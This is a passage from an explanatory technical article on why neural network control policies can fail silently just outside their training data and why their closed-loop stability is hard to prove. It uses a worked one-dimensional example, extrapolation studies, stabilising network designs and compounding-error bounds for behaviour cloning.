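# Silent failure of neural control policies near the edge of their training data, and why their stability is hard to prove

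## What a neural control policy is and what it means for one to fail silently

A neural control policy is a trained neural network that steers a machine. Many times a second, it takes in numbers that describe the machine and outputs a command, such as a torque for a joint or an angle for a rudder. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, traces the first attempts to the 1960s and credits the present revival to faster hardware, shared software and deep networks that accept camera images as input. Neural policies are appealing partly because a large enough network can approximate any continuous control law as closely as its designer wishes. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, point out that a network also needs little computation compared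 with solving an optimisation problem at every step, so it fits on a small embedded computer.

These advantages come with two difficulties. A policy can work well in the situations in its training data but fail slightly outside them without giving any sign. The simple stability tests that engineers use for older controllers also do not apply to neural policies.

### Plant, policy and closed loop

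Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Its state, x, is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment: for a pendulum the angle and the angular speed, for a robot arm two such numbers per joint. The policy π turns the state into an action u, and the plant's dynamics f turn state and action into the next state, x⁺:

x⁺ = f(x, u) with u = π(x), and therefore x⁺ = f(x, π(x)).

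The last equation describes the closed loop, plant and policy together, in the form that *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses. The action no longer appears in it. Once the designer fixes the policy, the starting state and any outside disturbances determine everything that follows. In a closed loop, as Everett stresses, the network's output at one step influences its own input at the next. An image classifier's error on one photograph, by contrast, does not affect which photograph it receives next.

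Few real policies read the state directly. Most read noisy, incomplete measurements from sensors such as cameras, encoders and gyroscopes. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) therefore places a separate measurement equation between the plant and the policy, and lets disturbances enter both the plant and the measurements. A policy that reads the last few measurements fits the same scheme if we count the older measurements as part of the state.

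A plant with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what matters. The one used here throughout is an invention for illustration:

x⁺ = 1.5x + u, with the target at x = 0.

Without control, this plant is unstable. From x = 0.1 it moves to 0.15, then 0.225, and passes 1 on the sixth step. An expert who always applies u = −x changes the loop to x⁺ = 0.5x, which halves the distance from the target at every step.

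### How a policy learns

The first of the two usual training methods is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to copy an expert. Someone records states and the actions that a skilled operator or an existing controller took in them. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the recorded actions, typically by minimising the average squared difference. The calculation does not include the plant's dynamics. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, learn from demonstrations this way.

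The other method, reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to favour actions that scored better. Most of this happens in simulation because, as *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, learning on the real machine is often too dangerous and takes too many attempts. Engineers then transfer the policy to the hardware, often without further training. Everett lists several studies in which small uncertainties absent from the simulator substantially degraded learned policies. Roboticists call this problem the sim-to-real gap.

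Whether trained by behaviour cloning or reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a limited set of situations, called its training distribution. In behaviour cloning, these are the states the expert visited, which include few bad ones if the expert is good. In reinforcement learning, they are the situations the simulator produced, with the friction, masses and delays its programmers chose.

### Stability

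A closed loop is stable if it stays near its target when it starts near it and, given time, returns to it. Write x(k) for the state after k steps and ‖x‖ for its distance from the target. In symbols:

for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x(0)‖ < δ implies ‖x(k)‖ < ε for all k, and x(k) → 0.

A plant that circles its target forever at a small constant distance stays near the target but never returns to it. Here, "stability" means what textbooks call "asymptotic stability", which requires both staying near and returning.

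The definition concerns only starting points close to the target, and leaves open how close they must be. A drone that recovers from a tilt of one degree and falls out of the sky at five is stable, strictly speaking. The useful quantity is the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the loop comes back:

R = { x(0) : x(k) → 0 as k → ∞ }.

Checking membership of R by following trajectories would take forever, since there are infinitely many of them and each has no last step. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this in the 1890s. His method needs a function V that behaves like energy, zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

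V(0) = 0, and for every other x in the region, V(x) > 0 and V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x).

A marble in a bowl with friction loses energy until it rests at the bottom, and we can know this without computing its path. For the expert's loop, V(x) = x² can play the role of energy. The next state is 0.5x, so V falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step. Because this holds from every state, checking a single step is enough to prove that the state converges to zero.

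Detailleur and colleagues also require that the loop never leave the region where the inequality holds. Otherwise V could fall at a step that takes the state outside that region, where nothing has been checked. When this condition holds, the whole region lies inside the region of attraction.

### What engineers could rely on before

When the plant and controller are both linear, stability can be checked without searching for V. The closed loop is x⁺ = Ax for a fixed matrix A, so the state after k steps is Aᵏ times the starting state. Each step multiplies the state's component along an eigenvector of A (a direction that A only stretches, shrinks or flips) by the corresponding eigenvalue λ. Powers of a number smaller than 1 in absolute value shrink to zero, so the loop is stable exactly when |λ| < 1 for every eigenvalue of A, including complex ones (Chen, *Stability*, lecture slides). A single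 eigenvalue with |λ| > 1 makes it unstable. The result holds for every starting state, because a linear loop that returns to equilibrium from all nearby states also does so from distant ones.

In the made-up example A is the single number 1.5 without control and 0.5 with the expert.

No plant matches its model exactly, so engineers also ask how much error the loop tolerates. They have long measured this with two numbers, the gain margin and the phase margin. *Discrete Feedback Systems 1* (Gáspár, Szabó and Bokor, 2019) defines these as the change in gain (the strength of the response) or in phase that brings the loop just to the edge of instability. If the expert's commands act on the plant with g times the intended strength, the loop becomes x⁺ = (1.5 − g)x, which is stable for g between 0.5 and 2.5. The state would therefore still return to zero if the controller lost almost half its effect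 or more than doubled it.

A delay in the loop, perhaps from a slow processor, shifts every oscillation by some fraction of its cycle. The phase margin is how large this shift can get, in degrees, before the loop stops being stable. For the expert's loop it is about 41°. A delay of one full step in each command reaches this limit, which we can show without frequency analysis. The loop becomes x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) − x(k−1), and its state is the last two values of x. Both eigenvalues have an absolute value of exactly 1, so the deviation swings from side to side and never dies away.

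Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, give ±6 decibels of gain (a factor of about two either way) and 45° of phase as typical requirements. The expert barely meets the gain requirement and narrowly misses the phase requirement. Such figures can mislead. One loop in their tutorial has a phase margin of 45° and tolerates any gain factor between 0.2 and 2.1, yet a small change in gain and phase together can make it unstable. Engineers who shaped simple controllers by hand rarely produced such a loop, because their designs had too few adjustable parts. Seiler and colleagues warn that automated optimisation over a rich class of controllers can produce one, improving both margins while making the loop more fragile.

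Training a neural network is an automated search over a very rich class of controllers, and the engineer lacks even imperfect figures for judging their stability. As Detailleur and colleagues note, the traditional conditions for linear systems do not directly apply to a loop that contains a neural network, because there is no matrix A whose eigenvalues determine stability for all states. Li and colleagues point out that safety-critical uses call for guarantees that testing alone cannot give.

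### Three ways to be slightly outside the data

An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it is rare or absent in the policy's training data. Inputs can be OOD in different ways, and a check that detects one kind may miss another.

The simplest case is a value beyond the range in the training data. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a policy trained with either friction varying from 0.5 to 1 and gravity fixed at 1, or gravity varying from 0.5 to 1 and friction fixed at 1. A test with friction at 0.2 is below any value used in training, and according to the survey, standard methods give no reason to expect correct behaviour at entirely unseen values.

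Friction and gravity might instead both be 0.5, values that each occurred in training but never together. The survey calls this combinatorial interpolation. It is the more dangerous case in practice, because a program that compares each quantity with its recorded minimum and maximum would accept the input as familiar. *Contextualize Me* (2022) tested this with two trained agents, one of which received the physical parameters as an extra input. When training had covered a full rectangle of parameter values, both agents did fairly well inside it and over sizeable areas beyond it. Neither was reliable on new combinations of values that had each occurred in training.

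The third possibility is that a familiar scene looks different. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) separates changes to what the robot's camera records from changes to what the robot ought to do. If a robot must put a carrot on a plate, a new lamp, another table surface or a shifted camera alters the images but can leave the right behaviour much the same. The plant's state may still be within the training range, and only the measurement has changed. This problem is common for VLAs but does not affect policies that use only joint angles and speeds. The taxonomy also includes the reverse case, such as a heavier carrot that looks the same. It requires different behaviour, but the first image does not show that its weight is outside the training range.

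There is no general measure of what counts as "slightly" outside the training data. If the state is a single number and the training range ends at 1, then 1.05 is clearly just outside it. This is harder to judge for images, because dimming a lamp changes nearly every pixel even though a person hardly notices.

Policies often cope with unfamiliar inputs, so an unfamiliar input is not in itself a failure. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) requires a second warning sign, taken from the policy's actions, partly because some runs with unfamiliar observations end well.

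### Silent failure

Many failures in a control system leave evidence that a person or a program can act on. A crashed program stops sending commands, and a timer detects the gap. A broken sensor returns an error code. A saturated actuator, such as a motor already pushing as hard as it can, appears in the log as a command stuck at its maximum. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, classifies failures partly by whether the system signals them to its users.

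A silent failure, in the sense used here, is a failure during which the policy keeps issuing ordinary-looking actions and no alarm comes in time to act. The commands arrive on schedule, in the right format and within the actuator's limits. Each might be exactly right in some other state. A standard network makes this easy, since it returns an action for every input of the right size and has no separate output for inputs unlike its data. (Designers of distributed computers use "fail-silent" for nearly the opposite, a component that stops sending anything once it fails.)

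A silent failure can still be visible. *ActProbe* (2026), a study of failure detection in robots, describes policies that hesitate at critical moments, drift away from the task or commit to actions they cannot undo. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds robots that stall because the policy repeats the same output, and warns that failures may come abruptly and without clear signs beforehand. A person standing beside the robot would see some of this. Whether the failure counts as silent depends on who or what is watching and on how much time is left, so the same wrong motion can be silent on one machine but not on another with a better monitor.

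### The example in full

Suppose that a network learns a policy for the made-up plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u by behaviour cloning, from recordings of the expert that cover only states with |x| ≤ 1. The network uses the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is flat for negative z and rises in a straight line for positive z. A sum of such functions is piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of straight segments that meet at kinks.

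Suppose further that the network copies the expert perfectly on the data and that its kinks fall exactly at the edges. Its slope is −1 up to x = 1, and from there on some other number s, with a mirror image for negative x:

π(x) = −x for |x| ≤ 1,
π(x) = −1 + s(x − 1) for x > 1,
π(x) = 1 + s(x + 1) for x < −1.

Both assumptions are tidier than life, since real networks copy imperfectly and put their kinks in less convenient places. A handful of ReLU units is enough to build this policy:

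π(x) = −x + (s + 1)·(ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1)).

For |x| ≤ 1, both ReLU terms are zero, so s has no effect on the output. The error on the training data is therefore zero whatever value s takes.

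## Working out what the network does beyond its data

In the example, one neuron on each side of the target sets the slope s. With its own parameters written out, the right-hand neuron is

a·ReLU(wx + b), with w = 1, b = −1 and a = s + 1.

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, the rate at which the error on the data changes with that parameter. The gradients for a, w and b are zero unless wx + b is positive for some recorded state, and it never is, because the recordings stop at x = 1. Training therefore leaves this neuron unchanged, however many recordings from |x| ≤ 1 are added, and s keeps its random initial value.

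Initial weights usually come from a distribution symmetrical about zero. Over many training runs, a then averages 0 and s averages −1, the expert's own slope. But the machine uses only one trained network, and a single run may end with s = −1.6 or s = 0.3.

Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction c at each step. For a weight that affects the error on the data, the gradient counteracts most of the shrinking. Nothing counteracts the shrinking of a, so after k steps a is (1 − c)ᵏ times its initial value. With c = 0.0001, a falls to a hundredth of its initial value in about 46,000 steps. By then s is close to −1, and the policy is almost exactly the expert's −x everywhere.

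This outcome is harmless, but it came from the regulariser (the part of training that favours small weights), not the data. Suppose the plant were harder to hold beyond x = 1 and needed a push of −2x there. The recordings would be the same, so the same training would still produce −x.

### Many functions fit the same data

Larger networks have this problem too. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that for any finite range of training inputs, infinitely many processes agree to any chosen tolerance inside the range but differ arbitrarily outside it. Its example is a sine wave recorded from −π to π. A periodic function and a polynomial both fit these data, but they soon diverge outside the range.

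An engineer can sometimes keep the network from extrapolating wrongly by choosing better inputs. For example, the engineer can replace an angle with its sine and cosine. These repeat every revolution, so a joint that has turned one revolution too far still gives the network inputs that occurred in training. The network could not have learned from the recordings that angles repeat.

A network's behavior is as unconstrained in a gap within its training data as it is beyond the edge of the data. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes networks trained only on inputs of exactly 0 and 1. All of them predicted well at 0 and 1, but their behavior in between varied with the random seed. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs made their behavior in between much more predictable.

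### What common designs do far from the data

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output along any ray eventually follows a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, measured how soon this happens. They trained ReLU networks of various depths and widths on curved functions, then fitted straight lines to the outputs along rays leaving the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation, so the networks became nearly linear almost immediately outside that range. For two-layer networks of infinite width, they proved that the slope approaches its final value at a rate proportional to 1/distance.

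If the expert is linear, a network that continues in a straight line can match it beyond the data. Xu and colleagues proved that the same idealised networks recover a linear function everywhere, given enough data covering every direction from the origin. The example's recordings cover both directions, so an infinitely wide network would learn s = −1. This guarantee does not extend to a small network with an idle neuron. It also does not apply when some input never varies in the recordings, such as when all flights are made at one speed, and such data produced much larger errors in the experiments.

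For control, what matters most about the line a ReLU network's output follows beyond its data is its sign and steepness. An unstable plant often needs a push that grows with the deviation, and a ReLU network can provide one. If the slope has the wrong sign, the push eventually points away from the target and grows until the actuator reaches its limit, which is visible in the log.

Smooth variants of ReLU are not necessarily safer. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network that used GELU, a common one, and found that it diverged in both directions. GELU itself is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, so one might have expected the network to flatten in one direction.

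Networks built from tanh neurons flatten because each neuron levels off at −1 or 1. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) claims that they converge exponentially to a constant as they approach the border of the training domain, and that the constant depends heavily on the training data. They probably don't always flatten that early. For example, tanh(0.1x) is still almost straight at x = 3, regardless of where the data end. A command that levels off is right if the expert's command does too. In the example, a constant push of −1 beyond x = 1 works only up to x = 2, where the plant's own growth of 0.5x cancels it.

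Designers can also bound the output of a ReLU network by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and so removes most of the information about the input's size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained ReLU networks on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. Plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data without limit, while those with a single normalisation layer soon levelled off. The motivating case is a controller that sets a robot arm's voltages from camera images and meets a brighter scene than any in training.

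Ziomek and colleagues' guarantee is narrower than their paper's title suggests. It applies to infinitely wide networks, and it bounds the average output over random initialisations, not the output of each network. They also prove that some networks with layer normalisation can fit the training data as well as possible and still give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere, so the bound depends on how training selects among the weights that fit. They say that a bounded output need not be correct. On an unstable plant, a bounded control input becomes too weak to bring the system back once it has drifted far enough.

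Policies that read camera images may behave differently again. Kang, Setlur and colleagues tested image and text networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs (*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, 2023). The outputs tended to drift towards one constant, usually close to the single output that minimises average training loss. For a network trained on squared error, as in simple behaviour cloning, that output is the average training label.

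Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers. Signals from familiar inputs line up with the directions that the weight matrices amplify. Signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well and shrink from layer to layer, until the biases, which do not depend on the input, determine most of the output. One exception was a network that estimated age from faces. Blurring the images moved its output towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved it away, perhaps because the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

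The average action is a good default on some machines. If the commands are velocities for a slow robot arm and average out near zero, the arm stops. The example's recordings are symmetrical, so their average action is also zero, but a camera-based policy that drifted to zero would leave an unstable plant uncontrolled. That output would also raise less suspicion than a runaway command, because it looks ordinary.

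A designer can try to make the default safe. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a network predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes (+1 if right, −4 if wrong) or for abstaining (0). Its default prediction was −3.5 for every class, so it abstained more often as the images became stranger. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. The idea is promising for robots but unproven, because Kang and colleagues left imitation learning and other control policies for future work.

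Ziomek and colleagues suggest why Kang's team found that network outputs level off outside the data, while Xu's team found that they grow linearly. In very high dimensions, the idealised wide ReLU network is almost constant for inputs of moderate size, and most such inputs may lie outside the data. On this account, a policy's output outside its data is more likely to be nearly constant if the policy reads thousands of pixels, and to change linearly if it reads only six joint angles.

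### Accurate networks that failed to stabilise

Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, compared networks' accuracy on test data with their stability in the closed loop. They controlled an unstable variant of Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, reduced to 64 state variables and two controls. They computed optimal trajectories from random starting states and trained networks on 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 trajectories. They repeated each training run ten times with new trajectories and initial weights, then measured accuracy on 66,060 states from 400 further trajectories.

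For the closed-loop test, the researchers simulated every controller from the same 100 starting states, all at a distance of 1.2 from the target, which is about the greatest distance in the training data. They recorded each controller's worst final distance because a controller that fails from even one start is unreliable.

Standard networks stabilised the plant only if their test accuracy was high, and some very accurate ones still failed. In one simulation, the network followed the optimal trajectory closely until about time 15 and then went unstable.

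The remedy was to build a classical controller into the network. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the best linear feedback, u = −Kx, for a linear approximation of the plant near the target and a quadratic cost. With the target at x = 0 and no action needed there, the design called u-QRnet is

u = σ(−Kx + N(x) − N(0)),

where N is an ordinary network and σ smoothly limits the command to the actuator's range. Subtracting N(0) ensures that the action at the target is exactly zero, so the plant can rest there. A standard network gives no such assurance. A sister design, λ-QRnet, applies the same construction to the gradient of the remaining cost and computes the action from that.

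Every u-QRnet and λ-QRnet, including those with very low test accuracy, stabilised the plant from all 100 starts. Two networks of an earlier design, which also contained an LQR term but did not force the target to be a resting point, failed. Among the controllers that worked, the more accurate ones had lower control costs, and most beat LQR alone.

One gap remained. N has a slope of its own at the target, so the total slope there is close to −K but not equal to it. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022), in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, closed this gap in two ways. The "Jacobian" version subtracts N's slope:

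u = σ(sat(−Kx) + N(x) − N(0) − N′(0)x),

where sat cuts off the LQR command at the actuator's limits. The "matrix" version lets the network output a matrix and multiplies it by the state, so that the learned part is (N(x) − N(0))x. In both, the slope at the target is exactly −K even before training, which guarantees stability close to the target. The researchers built each version for the action and for the cost gradient, and all four designs stabilised the Burgers plant from every start.

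The correction can cause a problem far from the target. If N consists of tanh neurons, N(x) levels off while −N′(0)x keeps growing, so the sign of the command there depends on the slope that N happened to have at the target. The 2021 form avoids this problem because its growing term is −Kx.

The 2022 paper also tested the networks on a harder plant, a fixed-wing drone with 13 state variables that had to recover from almost any attitude. Most standard networks failed, including well-trained ones. Some settled into steady flight at the wrong altitude, course or attitude, a failure that is easy to miss. The redesigned networks also had some trouble but clearly did better, and they recovered from some starting states where LQR failed. When the drone started off course and pitching down, one matrix network's control cost was 0.95% above the optimum, compared with 36% above for LQR.

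All of these results come from simulations with a known model of the plant. The comparison is still strong evidence against substituting test accuracy for closed-loop tests, because the networks with built-in feedback could be less accurate but more stable.

### Why a low test error is weak evidence

Near the target the correct action is small, so even a badly wrong slope produces only small errors. Suppose a network copies the expert's −x except for |x| < 0.1. Its slope is −0.4 up to |x| = 0.05, then −1.6 up to 0.1, where its action matches the expert's again. Its average error over the training range is 0.0015, when the largest action is 1. At the target, however, the loop multiplies each small deviation by 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so the state settles about 0.055 away instead of at the target.

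In this case the damage is slight. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in general, if the largest error anywhere in the region is below a threshold set by the plant, a state that starts close enough to the target ends up within a distance of it proportional to that error. Above the threshold, the result gives no guarantee. The condition does not depend on the average error.

A test set reveals only the largest error among its own points. If the worst errors occupy a fraction p of the region, N test points drawn independently and uniformly will all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Along a line, a patch half as wide as the region has p = 0.5, and a handful of points will usually find it. In 64 dimensions, a patch half as wide as the region in every direction fills about one part in 2 × 10¹⁹ of it, and 66,060 points would almost certainly miss the patch. The researchers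 therefore recommend searching for the worst error with an optimisation algorithm instead of sampling at random.

The test points at the edge are also limited because they come from the expert's trajectories. These trajectories head inwards, so the points provide little information about states that only a faulty policy would reach.

### Checking a particular policy

A good first step is to plot the network's action along rays that leave the data. Each ray starts at a recorded state near the edge and leads away from it in small steps. The plot shows the network's command at each step beside the one given by the expert or computed from a model of the plant. For the example with s = 0.5, the plot would show the push weakening from −1 at x = 1 to zero at x = 3 and pointing away from the target beyond that. The directions in which the plant is hardest to hold are good ones to try first.

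A system with 64 state variables has only 128 rays along the axes but about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations of rising and falling variables, so plots will miss most of the combinations. For a camera policy, moving in a straight line through pixel space soon produces images that no camera would take. Gradually dimming the light or shifting the camera is more realistic, but a network's response to one kind of change does not reliably predict its response to another, as with the blurred and speckled faces.

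The next step is to train several copies of the network with different random seeds, preferably on different samples of the data, and plot their outputs on the same rays. Where the outputs differ, the data did not determine the answer. The same disagreement can serve as an alarm during operation. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data did determine the answer. With weight decay, every copy in the example has s close to −1, although the recordings contain no information about s. Image networks that all drift to the average action will also agree. Rocha and colleagues report a test in which ensembles of deep networks were confidently wrong on inputs far from their training data.

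Checking the slope at the target takes the least computing. The engineer first finds where the closed loop comes to rest, because a standard network may have moved that point. The engineer then computes the matrix of slopes of the whole loop there and checks its eigenvalues as for a linear loop. Each must have magnitude below one, or a negative real part if the model is in continuous time. This is easy even for a 64-by-64 matrix. A camera policy is harder to check because the engineer must also know how the image changes with the state. In a ReLU network, a kink may run through the resting point, leaving no single slope to check.

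Even a perfect result at the target leaves the region of attraction unknown. The drone's LQR controller has the right slope there by construction, but it still could not recover from some starting states.

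## Estimating how far feedback carries a small error

Each action affects the policy's next input, so a wrong action can lead to a state less like the training data, where the next action will probably be worse. Researchers call this process compounding error, and it can move the system into states outside the training data.

The effect of a small error depends on whether the closed loop shrinks or amplifies deviations. Suppose the policy's action is always off by a small amount e. The expert's loop in the made-up example halves every deviation at each step, so the errors add up to e + e/2 + e/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2e. If the loop doubled deviations instead, the same errors would add up to about 1,000e after ten steps.

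### The escape point in the example

Beyond x = 1 the example policy is −1 + s(x − 1), where the training data leave s undetermined. Putting this into x⁺ = 1.5x + u gives

x⁺ = (1.5 + s)x − (1 + s).

The state stays put where x⁺ = x, which happens at

x* = (1 + s)/(0.5 + s).

Subtracting x* from both sides of the first equation gives x⁺ − x* = (1.5 + s)(x − x*), so each step multiplies the distance from x* by 1.5 + s. For s above −0.5, this factor exceeds 1 and the state moves away from x*. A state below x* falls back into the training range and then to the target, while a state above x* escapes. The escape point x* is 2 for s = 0, 1.5 for s = 0.5 and 1.2 for s = 2.

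When s is between −2.5 and −0.5, the system recovers from every starting point. Below −2.5, the policy pushes too hard and the state overshoots. At s = −3, a state that starts at 4 alternates between 4 and −4 forever, and one that starts further out diverges in growing swings.

With s = 0.5, a start at 1.4 runs 1.3, 1.1, 0.7, 0.35 and settles. A start at 1.6 goes the other way:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
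|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Action | −0.70 | −0.65 | −0.55 | −0.35 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 2.45 |

The first six actions all lie between −1 and 1, the range of the expert's recorded actions, so a monitor that checks only the size of the command would not react until step 6. But if the actuator can push no harder than 1, no command can bring the plant back once x exceeds 2, which happens at step 3, three steps before the alarm.

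The state must first get past x*. Inside the data the example policy is perfect, and it moves the state from x = 1 to x = 0.5. To push the state past x* from there, a disturbance would have to add more than 1.0 when s = 0.5, but only more than 0.7 when s = 2.

### A bound for policies that choose from a list

The classical estimate of compounding error applies to policies that pick one of several actions, such as left or right, so each choice either matches the expert's or does not. Let ε be the policy's error rate on states that the expert visits, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that over T steps the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and note that in some problems the excess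 does grow with the square of T.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the policy would make 0.1 mistakes per run if it always stayed on the expert's states. The bound allows up to 10. To see where the square comes from, suppose the policy gets every step wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake is about equally likely at any step, so on average it ruins half the run, and the expected number of wrong steps is about T²ε/2, or 5.

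At 50 commands a second, 100 steps last two seconds. After 20 seconds, T and the bound are both 1,000, so an error rate of one in a thousand no longer rules out the policy being wrong at every step.

### Asking the expert about the learner's states

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because a good expert rarely shows how to recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert program always jumped well before an obstacle. The learner sometimes got stuck against one because no recording showed how to get free.

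Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data in the states that the learned policy reaches. It first trains a policy on the expert's runs. That policy then drives, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled states to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. In the kart game, each round added one lap of data, and after 15 rounds the policy never fell off the track.

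If ε is the error rate on the policy's own states, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1u. u is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one wrong action ruins the rest of the run. The bound is then T²ε, which is no better than before.

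DAgger would repair the example policy only if a training run went beyond x = 1. If a run reached x = 1.6 even once, the expert would label that state −1.6, and training would start to adjust the idle neuron. But a policy that starts within the data and copies the expert perfectly never goes beyond x = 1, so DAgger would collect nothing new. DAgger also requires running an imperfect policy on the plant, which may be unacceptable for an aircraft.

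### Why continuous actions are harder

Torques and rudder angles are continuous, so a network rarely matches the expert exactly. Even an output of 0.4999 where the expert chose 0.5 is a mistake by the count above, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied what small numerical errors can lead to, rather than counting mistakes. Their learner receives n demonstrations of T steps each. It does not know the plant's dynamics, and it cannot try actions on the plant or query the expert.

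The other assumptions favour the learner. The expert is deterministic, and its policy and the plant both have limited slope and curvature. The plant is also stable in a strong sense, both with the expert and without any control. For any two runs x and x′ with actions u and u′,

‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C Σ ρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖,

where the sum runs over k from 1 to t, C is at least 1 and ρ is below 1. In words, the effect of a different start or a different action fades exponentially.

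Simchowitz and colleagues call a policy simple if its action depends smoothly on the current state alone, perhaps with added noise that has the same distribution in every state. They construct a family of problems in which a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to some small ε(n), which shrinks as n grows. Yet for every algorithm that returns a simple policy, some problem in the family makes the expected error in use at least

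c · min(1.05ᵀ ε(n), 1/(ML²)),

where c is a constant, L limits the policy's slope and M its curvature. The factor 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The bound covers every way of learning from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning that knows the cost function. A companion theorem shows that the large errors are not confined to rare runs.

### Two plants that look the same

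The proof rests on two plants with two state variables each. With the free parameter in the construction set to 0.4, they are:

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next x₁ | 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ | −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ |
| Next x₂ | −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂ | 0.2x₂ + u₂ |
| Expert's u₁ | −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ | 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂ |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.6x₁ | 0 |

Each expert turns its own plant into the same closed loop, in which x₁ becomes zero at once and x₂ shrinks to a fifth of its value at every step. If all demonstrations start with x₁ = 0, then x₁ stays at zero, both experts choose u₁ = −0.6x₂, and the recordings from the two plants are identical.

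Suppose a learner that copies these recordings responds to nonzero x₁ with u₁ = ax₁ − 0.6x₂. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + a on plant 1 and by a − 0.9 on plant 2. The loop is stable on plant 1 only for a between −2.4 and −0.4, and on plant 2 only for a between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of a stabilizes both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes the magnitude of x₁ grow by 15% per step on both plants, so a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

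Both plants are stable without control, so doing nothing would be safe. Plant 1 is stable because of the exchange between x₁ and x₂. The expert's −0.6x₂ term cuts that exchange, which is harmless because the expert also corrects x₁ directly. A learner that copies only the visible −0.6x₂ term removes the plant's own source of stability without adding the correction to x₁.

These experts are linear, so enough demonstrations would let a learner copy them exactly along x₁ = 0. To create a first error, Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region of starting states where the expert must cancel an unknown curved function to land exactly on the target. The learner knows that function only approximately, so it lands slightly off target along x₁. The expert never misses, so its data contain no examples of correcting such an error. This missing information is the same kind as the slope s in the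 example.

Ignorance of the plant is essential to the proof. A learner that knew the dynamics could reject every policy that destabilises them.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on their construction. During one run of behaviour cloning, the validation error on held-out expert data fell while the policy's error in use rose. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because their effects on the plant die out. The researchers built these problems to be hard, so the results do not show how often ordinary robots behave this way.

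### Unstable plants

If the plant may be unstable without control, as the made-up one is, the result no longer depends on the type of policy, which may be random, jump abruptly between actions and remember everything it has seen. Any algorithm that learns only from the expert's runs has an expected error of at least c · min(2ᵀ ε(n), 1) on some problem. Ignoring the constant c, an error of 0.001 can grow to 1 in ten steps.

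The theorem applies only when the state has a minimum number of variables, which grows with the logarithm of T. For 100 steps, the minimum is 43. Clever policies may still work on plants with fewer variables, so the theorem does not imply failure for every small unstable plant.

### Ways around the lower bounds

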